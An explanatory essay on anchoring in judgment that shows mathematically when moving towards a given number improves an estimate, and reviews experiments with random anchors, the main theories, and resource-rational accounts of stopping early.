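# Anchoring: when starting from a given number improves a judgment, and when sellers use it to mislead

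## What anchoring is, and when moving towards a given number should help

Anchoring is people's tendency, after seeing a number, to make an estimate closer to it than they otherwise would. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1974 with an experiment that took the number from a wheel of fortune. Researchers have since reported anchoring in court sentences, house valuations, negotiations and market forecasts. Textbooks commonly list it as an error of judgment, which seems right when the number comes from a wheel. But most of the numbers people see before making up their minds are things like a seller's price tag, a colleague's guess or last year's figure. Such a number may be good evidence, in which case ignoring it would be a mistake. Someone may also have supplied it because they profit if the estimate is wrong.

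### Terms and a measure

An anchor is a number that a person considers before giving their own estimate or price. Adjustment is the distance the person moves away from the anchor to reach a final answer. Tversky and Kahneman described people as estimating by starting at the anchor and moving away from it, usually stopping too soon. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, reviewed the existing experiments and found only limited evidence that people adjust step by step, though they considered the anchoring effect itself well established.

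Their review concentrates on anchors that carry no information about the answer, because if people agree that a number is irrelevant and still move towards it, nobody can defend the movement as a sensible use of evidence. This restriction makes the experiments easier to interpret, but it leaves out most price tags and forecasts. Those are often informative anchors, meaning that they tend to be higher when the true value is higher.

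Experimenters usually ask people whether a quantity is more or less than a given number, the anchor, and then ask them to estimate the quantity. One group gets a high anchor and another a low one. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman measured the effect by first having a separate group answer without an anchor. They set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that "low" and "high" meant the same thing across questions.

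The anchoring index is the gap between the average answers of the two anchored groups, divided by the gap between the two anchors. Suppose one group considers 100 and the other 500, and their answers average 250 and 350. The averages differ by 100 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 0.25. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and the index would be 1 if everyone gave their anchor as their answer.

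Measured values of the index can be high. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers by more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, some participants considered whether the tallest redwood is more or less than 1,000 feet tall, and others whether it is more or less than 85 feet. Their estimates averaged 839 and 165 feet, which gives an index of 0.74. For the number of African countries in the United Nations, anchors of 65 and 12 led to average estimates of 48 and 26, an index of 0.41. The United Nations has 54 African members, so people who saw the high anchor came much closer to the truth. The tallest redwood is about 380 feet, so on that question people who saw the low anchor came closer. The index does not reflect which anchor led to better estimates, because the true value is not used to calculate it.

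### Two chairs

Chapman and Johnson illustrate how anchoring can help or mislead with the example of someone who inherits an antique chair and wants to estimate its value. The heir remembers seeing a very similar chair, in slightly better condition, at a local dealer's. Starting from the dealer's price and subtracting something for the condition takes little effort and will probably give a reasonably accurate value. Suppose instead that the heir has seen a chair on a television programme about antiques. That chair is less similar, and its designer's signature makes it worth many thousands of dollars more. If the heir starts from its price and subtracts too little for the missing signature, the estimate will be far too high.

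The heir uses the same method both times, but in the first case the starting number is close to the value of the heir's own chair and the difference is easy to price. In the second, the difference is enormous and few people know what a signature is worth. The economist Collins (2025) gives a similar example in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, in which a buyer works out an offer for a four-bedroom house from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. Collins prefers to call anchoring a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can backfire in some settings, rather than a "bias".

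### How far to move

With a few assumptions, we can calculate exactly how far the heir should move towards the dealer's price. Suppose the heir first estimates the chair's value without looking at any price tag, and that this estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero. Its error variance is S. The dealer's price, treated as an estimate of what the heir's chair is worth, has a mean squared error T, the average of its squared distances from the truth. T is the price's variance plus the square of any constant bias, such as a markup the dealer puts on everything in the shop. Suppose also that the two errors are independent, so that an heir who guesses too high is no more likely than any other to meet a dealer who prices too high.

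The heir now moves a share w of the way from the first estimate to the dealer's price. With w at 0 the heir stays put, and with w at 1 the heir adopts the price outright. The error of the final answer is (1−w) times the heir's error plus w times the dealer's. Square this and take the average. The term that multiplies the two errors together drops out, because they are independent and the heir's own error averages zero, and the mean squared error that remains is

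(1−w)²S + w²T.

As w rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Setting the slope to zero gives the best share, S/(S+T), so the heir should move further towards the price when the heir knows less or the price is more accurate. Staying put leaves an error of S, and moving gives a smaller error whenever w is below 2S/(S+T), which is twice the best share. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) proves these results for a problem with the same structure, in which a researcher decides how far to blend the average from one hospital's trial with an average from somewhere else. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the idea to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the mix of two forecasts with the smallest error variance.

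If the heir's guesses and the dealer's prices are both unbiased and have a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 20 dollars, then S and T are both 400 and the best share is one half. Moving halfway cuts the mean squared error to 200 and the typical error to about 14 dollars. A third equally good and independent opinion would cut the mean squared error only to 133. Larrick (2026) makes this point in *Including anchors when seeking advice*, saying that the biggest marginal gain in accuracy comes from going from one judgment to two.

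If the dealer's prices also run 60 dollars too high, T rises by 60 squared, or 3,600, from 400 to 4,000. An heir who still moves halfway then has a typical error of about 33 dollars, compared with 20 for someone who never looked at the tag. The best share falls to about 9%, and moving more than about 18% of the way is worse than ignoring the tag. Even the best share barely helps, lowering the typical error from 20 dollars to about 19.

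But the tag is worthless only to somebody who does not know about the markup. An heir who knows that this dealer adds 60 dollars can subtract 60 from the tag. The result is as good as an honest price, and the best share is again one half. Rough knowledge also helps. If the heir subtracts only 40, a bias of 20 remains, T is 800, and moving a third of the way gives a typical error of about 16. So a reader who suspects that a number is inflated can correct it or give it less weight, and correcting it keeps far more of the information. More tags from the same shop would not help, because a constant bias does not average out.

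All of this requires knowing S and T, which hardly anybody does. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes how forecasters struggle even with records of past errors, because the weights they estimate are uncertain and often do worse than a plain average. But the error changes slowly around the best share, so somebody who moves only half as far as they should still gets three quarters of the possible gain. Moving halfway is harmful only if T is more than three times S, which for the heir means a tag with a typical error above about 35 dollars. Splitting the difference is therefore hard to beat between two people of roughly equal knowledge, neither of whom has a stake in the answer, unless one of their numbers has a large hidden bias.

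The formula also treats an estimate that is 20 dollars too high as being as bad as one that is 20 dollars too low. A buyer or seller may consider one of these errors worse, and the best share then changes. *Forecast combinations* reports work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse errors in one direction are than errors in the other.

### When the errors are not independent

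Suppose the heir and the dealer both took their figures from the same outdated auction guide. When one is too high, the other probably is as well, and agreement between them means less than it seems to. In the formula, the term that dropped out comes back. Write C for the average product of the two errors, and the mean squared error becomes

(1−w)²S + w²T + 2w(1−w)C.

Suppose a person's own estimate and the given number are both unbiased and have typical errors of 20 dollars. Moving halfway towards the given number reduces the typical error to about 14 dollars if the two errors are independent, and to about 17 dollars if their correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the typical error stays at 20 dollars.

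Moving towards the given number helps even less if that number is also the less accurate of the two. The best share to move is then (S−C)/(S+T−2C), which *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) derives for pairs of unbiased forecasts. The paper also shows that mixing them in positive shares helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. If an heir has a typical error of 20, a neighbour has one of 40, and their errors are independent, the heir should move 20% of the way to the neighbour's figure. At a correlation of 0.5, the heir should not move at all. Above 0.5, the best share is negative, as *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) sets out for pairs of measurements, so the heir would do best to move away from the neighbour's number. This is hard to use as advice because it depends on knowing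 the correlation precisely.

Experts may make the same errors because, as Broomell and Budescu point out in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they often have similar training and see the same data. The paper cites studies in which the correlation between experts' judgments was 0.60 for forecasts of *Time* magazine's page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement arises because the experts are all tracking the same truth, so the figures overstate how strongly their errors correlate. Still, shared errors greatly limit what extra experts add. By a formula that the paper takes from Clemen and Winkler, two experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are only as informative as 1.25 independent ones, and no number of such experts is as informative as two independent ones.

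People also create shared errors themselves when they tell an adviser what they think before asking. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for an estimate include one of their own between 20 and 50 percent of the time, and that those who do gain less from averaging the two opinions afterwards. Thinking the matter through before asking may not prevent this, since Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to reveal their number.

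The same thing can happen within one person's judgment. The formula assumes that the heir made an estimate before seeing the tag, but in most anchoring experiments the number comes first. Chapman and Johnson describe a study in which people considered whether Germany's mean temperature is above or below a given figure. After a low figure, they were quicker to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and after a high one, words like "hot" and "sun". If the anchor affects which facts come to mind, a person who weighs those facts and then also moves towards the anchor has counted the anchor twice. The heir can avoid this by writing down an estimate before looking at the tag.

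A number with no connection to the truth, such as the output of a wheel, also belongs here. The formula for independent errors would wrongly give it a positive best share, because its error is not independent of the heir's. If an heir's estimate already makes full use of what the heir knows, and the chair turns out to be worth more than the heir thought, then the estimate was too low. The random number was also lower relative to the truth than the heir would have expected, since it did not rise with the chair's value. Both errors include that surprise, which makes C exactly equal to S and the best share zero. This result doesn't apply to the dealer's price, which is an informative anchor because it tends to be higher for more valuable chairs.

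### Influence and too much influence

Chapman and Johnson define anchoring as an influence that leaves the final judgment "too close to the anchor". Any influence from a random number is too much, but an informative number leaves the judgment too close only when people move towards it by more than the best share. If an experiment randomly assigns people to one of two anchors, and everyone moves the same share w towards the one they saw, the two groups' average answers will differ by w times the gap between the anchors. The anchoring index is then w. Whether an index of 0.5 is too high depends on S and T.

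Experimenters do not always make that comparison. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran their study inside a mobile game whose players predict everyday outcomes. One question asked how long a flight from Toronto to Paris would take. Among players who unlocked an extra hint, some learned the longest flight time of a ten-day period, 6 hours 51 minutes, and others the shortest, 6 hours 23 minutes. The flight took 7 hours 4 minutes. The index averaged 0.61 over all their questions, against 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, and Yasseri and Reher attributed the effect to "irrational reliance" on the information. But in most of the questions the hints were true and relevant. By the formula, a share of 0.61 is right if the hint's typical error is about four fifths of the player's own, which is not unreasonable for someone guessing flight times. The index alone therefore doesn't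 show that players relied on the hints too much. There is some reason to suspect that they did, because they had already seen the previous week's flight time, and a player who knows that a figure is the longest of ten days should expect an ordinary flight to be shorter.

Moving towards a given number can be reasonable even when it makes a judgment worse. Collins discusses an experiment in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class after seeing a computer model's recommendation. The experimenters told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice rounds that matched that figure. In the test, the model was only 58% accurate, partly because the experimenters had reversed some of its predictions. They counted participants who followed its wrong predictions as anchored. Collins rightly objects that these participants were using the information they had. They gave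 the model a weight that suited the accuracy they had good reason to expect, and the experimenters were at fault for misinforming them.

That leaves four questions to ask about any number that comes before a judgment. Would it have been higher if the true value were higher? If not, it should get zero weight. Does its source gain if the person using it errs in a particular direction? From such an interested source, one should expect a bias in that direction, like the dealer's 60 dollars. Can one check the number against other sales or the source's record well enough to subtract the bias, or at least to put a limit on it? And how much does one already know? An heir who has dealt in antiques for thirty years has a small S and can ignore the tag, while one who has never bought a chair may do well to follow even a rather poor number.

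## Random numbers: the wheel of fortune and Social Security digits

The case for calling anchoring an error depends largely on experiments with random numbers, because a random number should not affect people's answers at all. In the two most famous of these experiments, the numbers changed people's answers a lot. When later experimenters had people roll a die themselves before pricing a bottle of wine, the rolls made almost no difference. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much a number affects people who truly believe it is random.

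### The wheel

Probably the best-known demonstration of anchoring, according to *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004), is Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. One of the questions was what percentage of the United Nations' member countries are African. Participants first said whether the percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. Those who saw a 10 estimated 25% on average, and those who saw a 65 estimated 45%.

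The averages differ by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the anchoring index is 0.36. If everyone moved the same share of the way toward the number they saw, people who never saw the wheel would have averaged about 34%.

We can also calculate how much this movement increases the error. The final answer is the person's own estimate plus w times the gap between that estimate and the wheel's number. If the person's own estimate makes full use of what they know, its error is unrelated to the gap, and the mean squared error rises by w² times the average squared gap. For somebody who would have said 34 and is equally likely to see a 10 or a 65, the gaps are 24 and 31 points, so a w of 0.36 adds about 100 to the mean squared error. A typical error of 15 points then becomes about 18.

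The wording of the original instructions may have enlarged the effect. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) quotes them as asking people to estimate "by moving upward or downward from the given number", which comes close to telling people to start there. Later experimenters usually ask only for a best estimate and still find anchoring, though often with numbers they chose themselves.

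### Digits and bids

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether people are more careful with their own money than with guesses about the United Nations, as an economist might expect. They showed 55 MBA students, at the first meeting of a market research course, six products without their prices. The average retail price was about 70 dollars. Each student turned the last two digits of their Social Security number, a US government identification number, into a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated their willingness to pay, the most they would give for it.

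The students had a reason to answer honestly. A random device determined whether a sale would depend on the yes-or-no answer or on the stated maximum. If it depended on the maximum, the device also drew a price, and the student bought the product at that price only if their maximum was higher. A student who overstated their maximum might have to pay more than the product was worth to them, and one who understated it might miss a bargain.

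Students whose digits were above the median still stated values 57 to 107 percent higher than the rest. The table shows the average price, in dollars, that the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest were willing to pay.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | 8.64 | 26.18 | 0.22 |
| Cordless keyboard | 16.09 | 55.64 | 0.49 |
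| Average wine | 8.64 | 27.91 | 0.24 |
| Rare wine | 11.73 | 37.55 | 0.32 |
| Design book | 12.82 | 30.00 | 0.21 |
| Belgian chocolates | 9.55 | 20.64 | 0.14 |

The index is based on the assumption that the digits were spread evenly from 00 to 99, so the two groups' average anchors differ by about 80 dollars. The index averages 0.27 over the six products. Each group had only 11 students, so one or two who badly wanted a keyboard could have moved their group's average a lot. But the correlation between digits and willingness to pay was statistically significant for every product.

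The students were much more consistent about which products were better. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness" because people know that one wine should cost more than another but have little idea what either is worth to them.

A student who has never bought a trackball might take any price as a hint about what trackballs cost. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an annoying noise, which has no shop price and can be fully judged by hearing it. Ninety students listened to the noise and turned the first three digits of their Social Security number into a payment, so that 678 became $6.78. They considered whether they would listen again for that sum, then stated the lowest payments they would accept for noises of various lengths. Students with digits below the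 median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76. It is hard to argue that the digits taught students something about a noise they had already heard, although they may have wondered what a laboratory usually pays for such a task.

Another experiment, in which the experimenters chose the numbers, tested whether people treat them as evidence about fair pay. The experimenters asked 44 students to price three different noises and suggested a payment for each, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents for some students and 90, 50 and 10 for others. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers, so the order should not have mattered if students were treating them as evidence. But students who had started at 90 cents asked for an average of 63 cents for the last noise, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though they had just seen 90. Ariely and colleagues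 conclude that people's first price is partly arbitrary and that they then price similar things to match it.

Competition did not remove the effect either. In an auction, groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to be paid for listening, after the experimenters had asked each group about either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids grew more alike within each group, but the 10-cent and one-dollar groups did not converge. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the one-dollar groups. Everyone in a group had seen the same number, so they could not correct one another.

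### Why a random number might matter

Psychologists have proposed several alternatives to Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people stop adjusting too soon, and these lead to different predictions about how a number affects people's judgments when they know it is random.

According to Mussweiler and Strack's selective accessibility explanation, the comparison question causes anchoring. Someone asked whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C first considers whether it could be 20°C, and looks for facts that would fit, such as memories of summer afternoons. When they then have to name a figure, those afternoons come to mind more easily than the winters, and the estimate comes out too high. This process doesn't depend on where the number came from, so an openly random number should bias estimates about as much as any other, provided that people seriously compare it with the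 quantity.

The theory also explains why the subject of the comparison matters. Mussweiler and colleagues report that considering a number for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affects later estimates of its width less than estimates of its height. If the number alone caused the effect, we would expect it to influence both estimates equally.

Conversational inference is a more charitable explanation. People usually have a reason for the questions they ask, so if a stranger asks whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, a listener may reasonably suppose that 800 is near the answer and give it some weight. On this explanation, the effect should disappear when the number is openly random, because the listener no longer has reason to take it as a hint.

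Mussweiler and colleagues accept that such inferences may contribute when a number is clearly relevant, but they deny that anchoring depends on them, because it also occurs with random numbers. It occurs with absurd numbers too. People who had considered whether Gandhi died at 140 gave higher estimates of his age at death.

This argument is weaker if participants doubt that the numbers are random. In the same chapter, Mussweiler and colleagues explain how to demonstrate anchoring in a classroom. The teacher sets the anchors about one standard deviation above and below the average answer of an earlier group, but tells participants that a device like a wheel of fortune picked the numbers. Participants therefore see several supposedly random numbers that are all fairly plausible answers. Anyone who notices this has good reason to doubt that the numbers are random and to suspect that they contain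 a hint.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed another explanation, called scale distortion. They suggest that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem, but not a person's impression of the object. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres sounds short, so they need a bigger number to express the same impression of a tall tower. Under this explanation too, it makes no difference whether the number is random. It also hardly matters which object people compare with the number. In one of Mochon and Frederick's experiments, a price moved estimates for a camera about equally whether people had compared it with the camera or with a GPS device. But the distortion should be brief, because the next number on the same scale would distort it again.

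Bahník (2021) tested this last prediction in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. In Prague, 512 people compared the sizes of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Angel Falls waterfall, with numbers from 1 to 1,000 metres. A display like a slot machine, with three spinning digits, produced a new number for each object. People estimated the sizes only after making all thirteen comparisons, and did so in the same order, so twelve other questions came between each number and its estimate.

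The numbers still clearly affected estimates, which were about 234 metres higher after the highest possible number than after the lowest (an index of 0.23). The estimate a person had just given for another object had a much smaller effect, adding about 35 metres for every 1,000. If scale distortion were the main cause, that previous estimate should have mattered most. Bahník notes that the theory could still hold if people remembered each number and thought of it again when estimating.

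The experiment is also among the best evidence that openly random numbers influence factual estimates. The numbers really were random, and participants knew their range in advance and watched the digits spin. But they could not check the machine, and Bahník accepts that some may not have believed it was random.

### The answer to the comparison question

Most researchers have ignored what people answer when asked whether the truth is higher or lower than the anchor. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, studied these answers using 106 students and 25 general knowledge questions, such as how long the river Elbe is. They set the anchors half or one standard deviation above and below the average answer of an earlier group. They call an answer expected if it places the truth below the high anchor or above the low one.

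People who gave unexpected answers showed a very large anchoring effect, with estimates about two standard deviations higher after high anchors than after low ones. Among people who gave expected answers, the overall difference was close to zero. Their estimates were 0.39 standard deviations higher after the high anchor when the anchors were far apart, but 0.26 standard deviations lower after the high anchor when the anchors were close together. A second study with 78 students found much the same pattern.

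Grau and Bohner infer that people look for facts that fit their own answer to the comparison, whereas according to the selective accessibility theory, they look for facts that fit the number. In their view, someone who decides that the Elbe is longer than 543 kilometres thinks of reasons why it is long. This would explain why only 3 of the 2,650 estimates in the first study exactly matched the anchor. It would also mean that a random number can harm estimates simply because people have to decide whether the true value is higher or lower, and some decide wrongly.

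But sorting people by their answers produces much of this pattern without any anchoring. Suppose the numbers have no influence. Among people who see the high anchor, those who answer "lower" are everybody except the highest guessers, so their average is low. For the same reason, people who answer "higher" to the low anchor have a high average. The effect then appears to reverse among people who gave these expected answers. If guesses follow a bell curve, the reversal would be about one standard deviation for the close anchors and 0.6 for the distant ones. Grau and Bohner found a much smaller reversal for the close anchors and none for the distant ones, which suggests that the numbers did influence people who gave the expected answers.

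The number also seems to influence the comparison itself. When the anchors were one standard deviation from the earlier group's average, about 16% of answers should have been unexpected if estimates followed a bell curve, but 27% were. That assumption is rough for things like river lengths, but the gap is large. People who see a high number are apparently more willing to believe that the truth is higher still.

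Ariely and colleagues have a similar idea about prices. A student whose digits are 25 might vaguely think that a bottle of wine is worth between 5 and 30 dollars. That range doesn't settle whether to buy at 25. If the student says yes, for whatever reason, then to be consistent, the most the student would pay must be at least 25 dollars, and anything better than this wine must be worth more.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues, who collected the answers of 21,359 people in 96 studies for *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (2022), write that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted. The failed replications they cite include work by Harris and colleagues, who in 2019 could not reproduce a key result supporting selective accessibility.

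### Do random numbers work as well as informative ones?

Most of the reasons Mussweiler and colleagues gave in 2004 for calling anchoring almost indestructible now look doubtful. They wrote that it occurred with clearly uninformative numbers, and that neither the extremity of the anchor nor people's motivation or expertise seemed to change it.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026), the largest summary of the evidence, combines 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than one from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after corrections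 for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

That average includes very different kinds of experiments, and about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Random numbers have smaller effects, on average, than informative ones. Schley and Weingarten report "reduced (or null) effects" for random numbers, as well as for anchors on a different dimension from the question and for numbers that people happen to see beforehand.

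Comparisons between studies can mislead, because studies that use random numbers may also differ from others in their questions, participants or payments. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids part of this problem by testing many such influences together in one large experiment, with 1,968 people and an analysis planned in advance. Anchors had weaker effects when they were less informative about the answer and when people felt they knew more about the subject. More extreme anchors had stronger effects. The overall pattern fitted the idea that people adjust from the anchor better than it fitted selective accessibility.

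The metastudy supports the importance of relevance in general more strongly than a special role for randomness. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint that reports both the meta-analysis and the metastudy, lists several influences on which the two agree. The list includes anchors from a different dimension but not random numbers.

In the meta-analysis, anchoring effects were smaller in studies that offered incentives or gave directional information, which tells people on which side of the anchor the truth lies. In the metastudy, both made little or no difference. The metastudy is probably the better guide to cause and effect because it varied both conditions on purpose, though larger payments might still matter.

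Research on prices shows how such a disagreement can arise. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies in which people stated what they would pay or accept for something. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.31 in studies without incentives, 0.24 where a choice might count for real money, and 0.16 where at least one choice certainly did. The studies also differed in ways besides incentives. For example, experimenters seldom use real money for expensive goods. When Li and colleagues took other features of the studies into account, they found no clear effect of incentives.

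The difference between kinds of anchor remained in this analysis. The correlation averaged 0.21 for random anchors, 0.28 for numbers that the experimenter gave without explanation, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the good, such as the price another buyer had paid. Random anchors therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in prices (the square of the correlation), and relevant ones for about 17%. Li and colleagues also cite two experiments, by Bavolár and colleagues and by Sugden and colleagues, that varied the anchor's relevance directly and had results in the same direction.

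Even 0.21 may be too high for numbers that people believe to be random. Li and colleagues count Social Security digits as random, along with dice. The digits have no connection with the value of a keyboard, but a student whose professor asks them to write down their digits and consider them as a price may think there is a reason for it.

### Rolling the die oneself

Ioannidis and colleagues tried to remove that suspicion. At the University of Amsterdam, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to set a price, while an experimenter watched. A six followed by a four meant 6.40 euros. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at the price they had rolled, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. As in the study with the MBA students, a random draw made it in each person's interest to answer truthfully.

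The half with the higher rolls asked for 6.07 euros on average and the other half for 5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce. For each extra euro on the die, people asked for about 2 cents more, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 cents less to 14 cents more. As an anchoring index, that is 0.02, and even the top of the interval, 0.14, is well below the MBA students' 0.24 and 0.32 for their two wines. With 316 people, the study was also nearly six times as large as the one with the MBA students.

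Several of the explanations do not easily account for this result. Everyone in Amsterdam answered a comparison question, so if that question brings to mind thoughts that fit the number, it should have done so here. Everyone had also committed to a yes or a no before naming a price, and the die gave them a number in euros, the same scale as the answer. Of the explanations, only conversational inference clearly predicts what happened.

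Ioannidis and colleagues then sorted 19 studies, including their own, by how random the anchor must have seemed. One group contained studies whose experimenters used a random device and explained the whole procedure. The only earlier work in this group was by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who in 2012 found no anchoring among 79 sellers and 78 buyers of familiar goods, or among 108 people who priced unfamiliar ones. The combined effect in this group was very close to zero. The effect was clear in studies where the anchor was informative or people might have thought it was.

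Ioannidis and colleagues class Social Security digits as "questionable" because about a third of the participants in an experiment by Chapman and Johnson said they had thought the digits informative. They conclude that people are too easily persuaded that a number means something, rather than helplessly drawn to random numbers. In the terms of the dealer's price tag, people would then be choosing a sensible share for how informative they think the number is, but overestimating how informative it is.

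This explains the Amsterdam result well but does not fully account for the MBA students' answers. Suppose only a third of the students believed the digits meant something and the rest ignored them. To produce an average index of 0.27, the believers' answers would have had to move about four fifths of the way to their digits. For the keyboard, their answers would have had to move well past the digits. Perhaps more people half believed than would admit it, or the small sample exaggerated the effect. Otherwise, the digits must also have influenced people who knew they meant nothing.

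In their comparison, Ioannidis and colleagues found stronger effects for questionable anchors than for informative ones. They infer that people read the questionable numbers as informative, but that should make the effects equal at most. A likelier reason is that about 85% of the weight in the informative group comes from a single set of experiments by Jung and colleagues, in which customers could pay what they wanted and moved only a little towards a suggested amount. Li and colleagues left those experiments out and found the strongest effects for relevant anchors.

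*Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) describes an online experiment in which participants learned different amounts about how their anchor had been produced. Those who knew more showed stronger anchoring, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If anchoring depended on believing in the number, more information about its origin should have weakened the effect.

This counts against the view that openness cures anchoring. A longer explanation may make people pay more attention to the number, or make it seem more important than it is. People online also have to take the experimenter's word for the procedure, whereas the participants in Amsterdam held the die. Whatever the reason, telling people in writing that a number is random does not have the same effect as letting them produce it themselves.

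### What a remaining effect would show

Supporters of the older view can reply that studies keep finding an effect of random numbers. The spinning digits in Prague produced an index of 0.23 on factual questions, in a study even larger than the one in Amsterdam. The average correlation for random anchors in the valuation studies is small but clearly above zero. The evidence for no effect at all comes from just two articles, both about prices. People who sell an ordinary bottle of wine have some idea what such bottles cost, but they may know much less about the height of a waterfall, so a number can more easily influence which facts they think of.

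The reply is fair, and it probably means some of the pull is automatic. This need not be harmful when the number is informative. It might even help someone who would otherwise give a colleague's estimate too little weight.

How much harm the pull does depends on the number. In the earlier example of the heir and the equally accurate, unbiased dealer, moving halfway to the tag price cuts the heir's typical error from 20 dollars to about 14. An additional automatic pull of 0.23 moves the heir 73% of the way and makes the typical error about 16 dollars, still much better than ignoring the tag. If the dealer secretly adds 60 dollars to every price, the best share to move is only about 9%. The same additional pull then moves the heir 32% of the way and raises the typical error to about 24 dollars, which is worse than ignoring the tag.

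## Stopping early: adjustment when time and effort are limited

People often anchor on a number they came up with themselves. Epley and Gilovich (2002), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, give the example of the year George Washington was elected president (1789). Few people know it, but most Americans know that the United States declared independence in 1776 and that Washington must have become president later, so they start from 1776 and adjust upward. Similarly, people who don't know the freezing point of vodka start from 32°F, the freezing point of water, and adjust downward.

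People choose a self-generated anchor like 1776 because it is probably close to the answer, unlike a number spun on a wheel. They know it is wrong, and they usually know which way to adjust. Epley and Gilovich think this method is often helpful, but that people tend to adjust too little.

People who adjust too little from 1776 can't have mistaken it for somebody's hint. Perhaps they stop because a slightly better answer isn't worth more time and effort. Their answers would then be somewhat biased but resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited time and mental effort.

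### Evidence from people's own starting points

For a 2001 article, Epley and Gilovich asked people to describe how they reached their answers. People mentioned adjusting from a starting number only when they had come up with it themselves. In two further experiments, some participants nodded while answering, which should make it easier to accept a value, and others shook their heads. Those who nodded stayed closer to the starting number, but again only if it was their own. Epley and Gilovich concluded that numbers supplied by an experimenter influence people in some way other than adjustment.

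*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) proposed that people stop adjusting as soon as they reach a plausible value. Someone who starts from 1776 and finds any year from 1785 to 1795 plausible would stop at 1785, the near edge of the range. In one test, 54 people estimated six quantities, such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. Most people start that estimate from the 365 days of an Earth year. Another group gave the range of values they found plausible for each quantity. On five of the six questions, the average estimate was closer to the starting number than the middle of that range was.

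The shortfall is usually modest. Across 19 questions from these experiments, people moved an average of about 81% of the way from their starting number to the truth. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's study, where the experimenters supplied high and low anchors, the gap between the two groups' estimates was about half the gap between the anchors. But people also know more about the questions for which they can find their own starting point.

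### Proposing small changes

Stopping at the first plausible value is a simple rule, but it doesn't specify how plausible that value must be. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) replaced the rule with a calculation that weighs the time spent adjusting against the error that remains. They assume that a person cannot look up the most plausible year, but can compare two years and judge how much better one fits what they know.

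The person starts with a guess, here 1776, and considers a small random change, which is as likely to go down as up. If the new year is more plausible than the current guess, they adopt it. If it is less plausible, they adopt it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current guess, so they would accept a year half as plausible half the time. They then consider another change from their current guess.

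If people always refused a worse guess, they would get stuck on one that was better than those near it, even when a better one lay further away. Sometimes accepting a worse guess avoids this, and after enough steps it makes each guess come up in proportion to its plausibility, whatever the starting point. For example, suppose that only two years are possible, and that 1789 is twice as plausible as 1785. Someone at 1785 always accepts a move to 1789, and someone at 1789 accepts the reverse move half the time. Moves in the two directions balance only if the person is at 1789 twice as often as at 1785.

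Statisticians call this the Metropolis-Hastings procedure. They use it to draw values from a complicated probability distribution when they can compare possibilities but cannot list them all. They often run it for thousands of steps and discard the early ones, known as the burn-in, because those still depend on the starting value. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people stop during the burn-in, so their answers are still biased towards the anchor.

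### The best place to stop

They show that, under mild conditions, the average bias stays below a limit that shrinks by a constant fraction with every step. The early steps therefore remove most of the bias. In a simplified case, each step removes exactly a fifth of the remaining bias.

Suppose that a person's knowledge, fully worked through, would lead to 1789, and that the person starts from 1776. The bias is 13 years at the start, 10.4 after one step, 8.3 after two, and 13 × 0.8ⁿ after n steps. Suppose also that each step adds 1 penalty point for time and effort, and each year of bias in the answer adds 1 penalty point.

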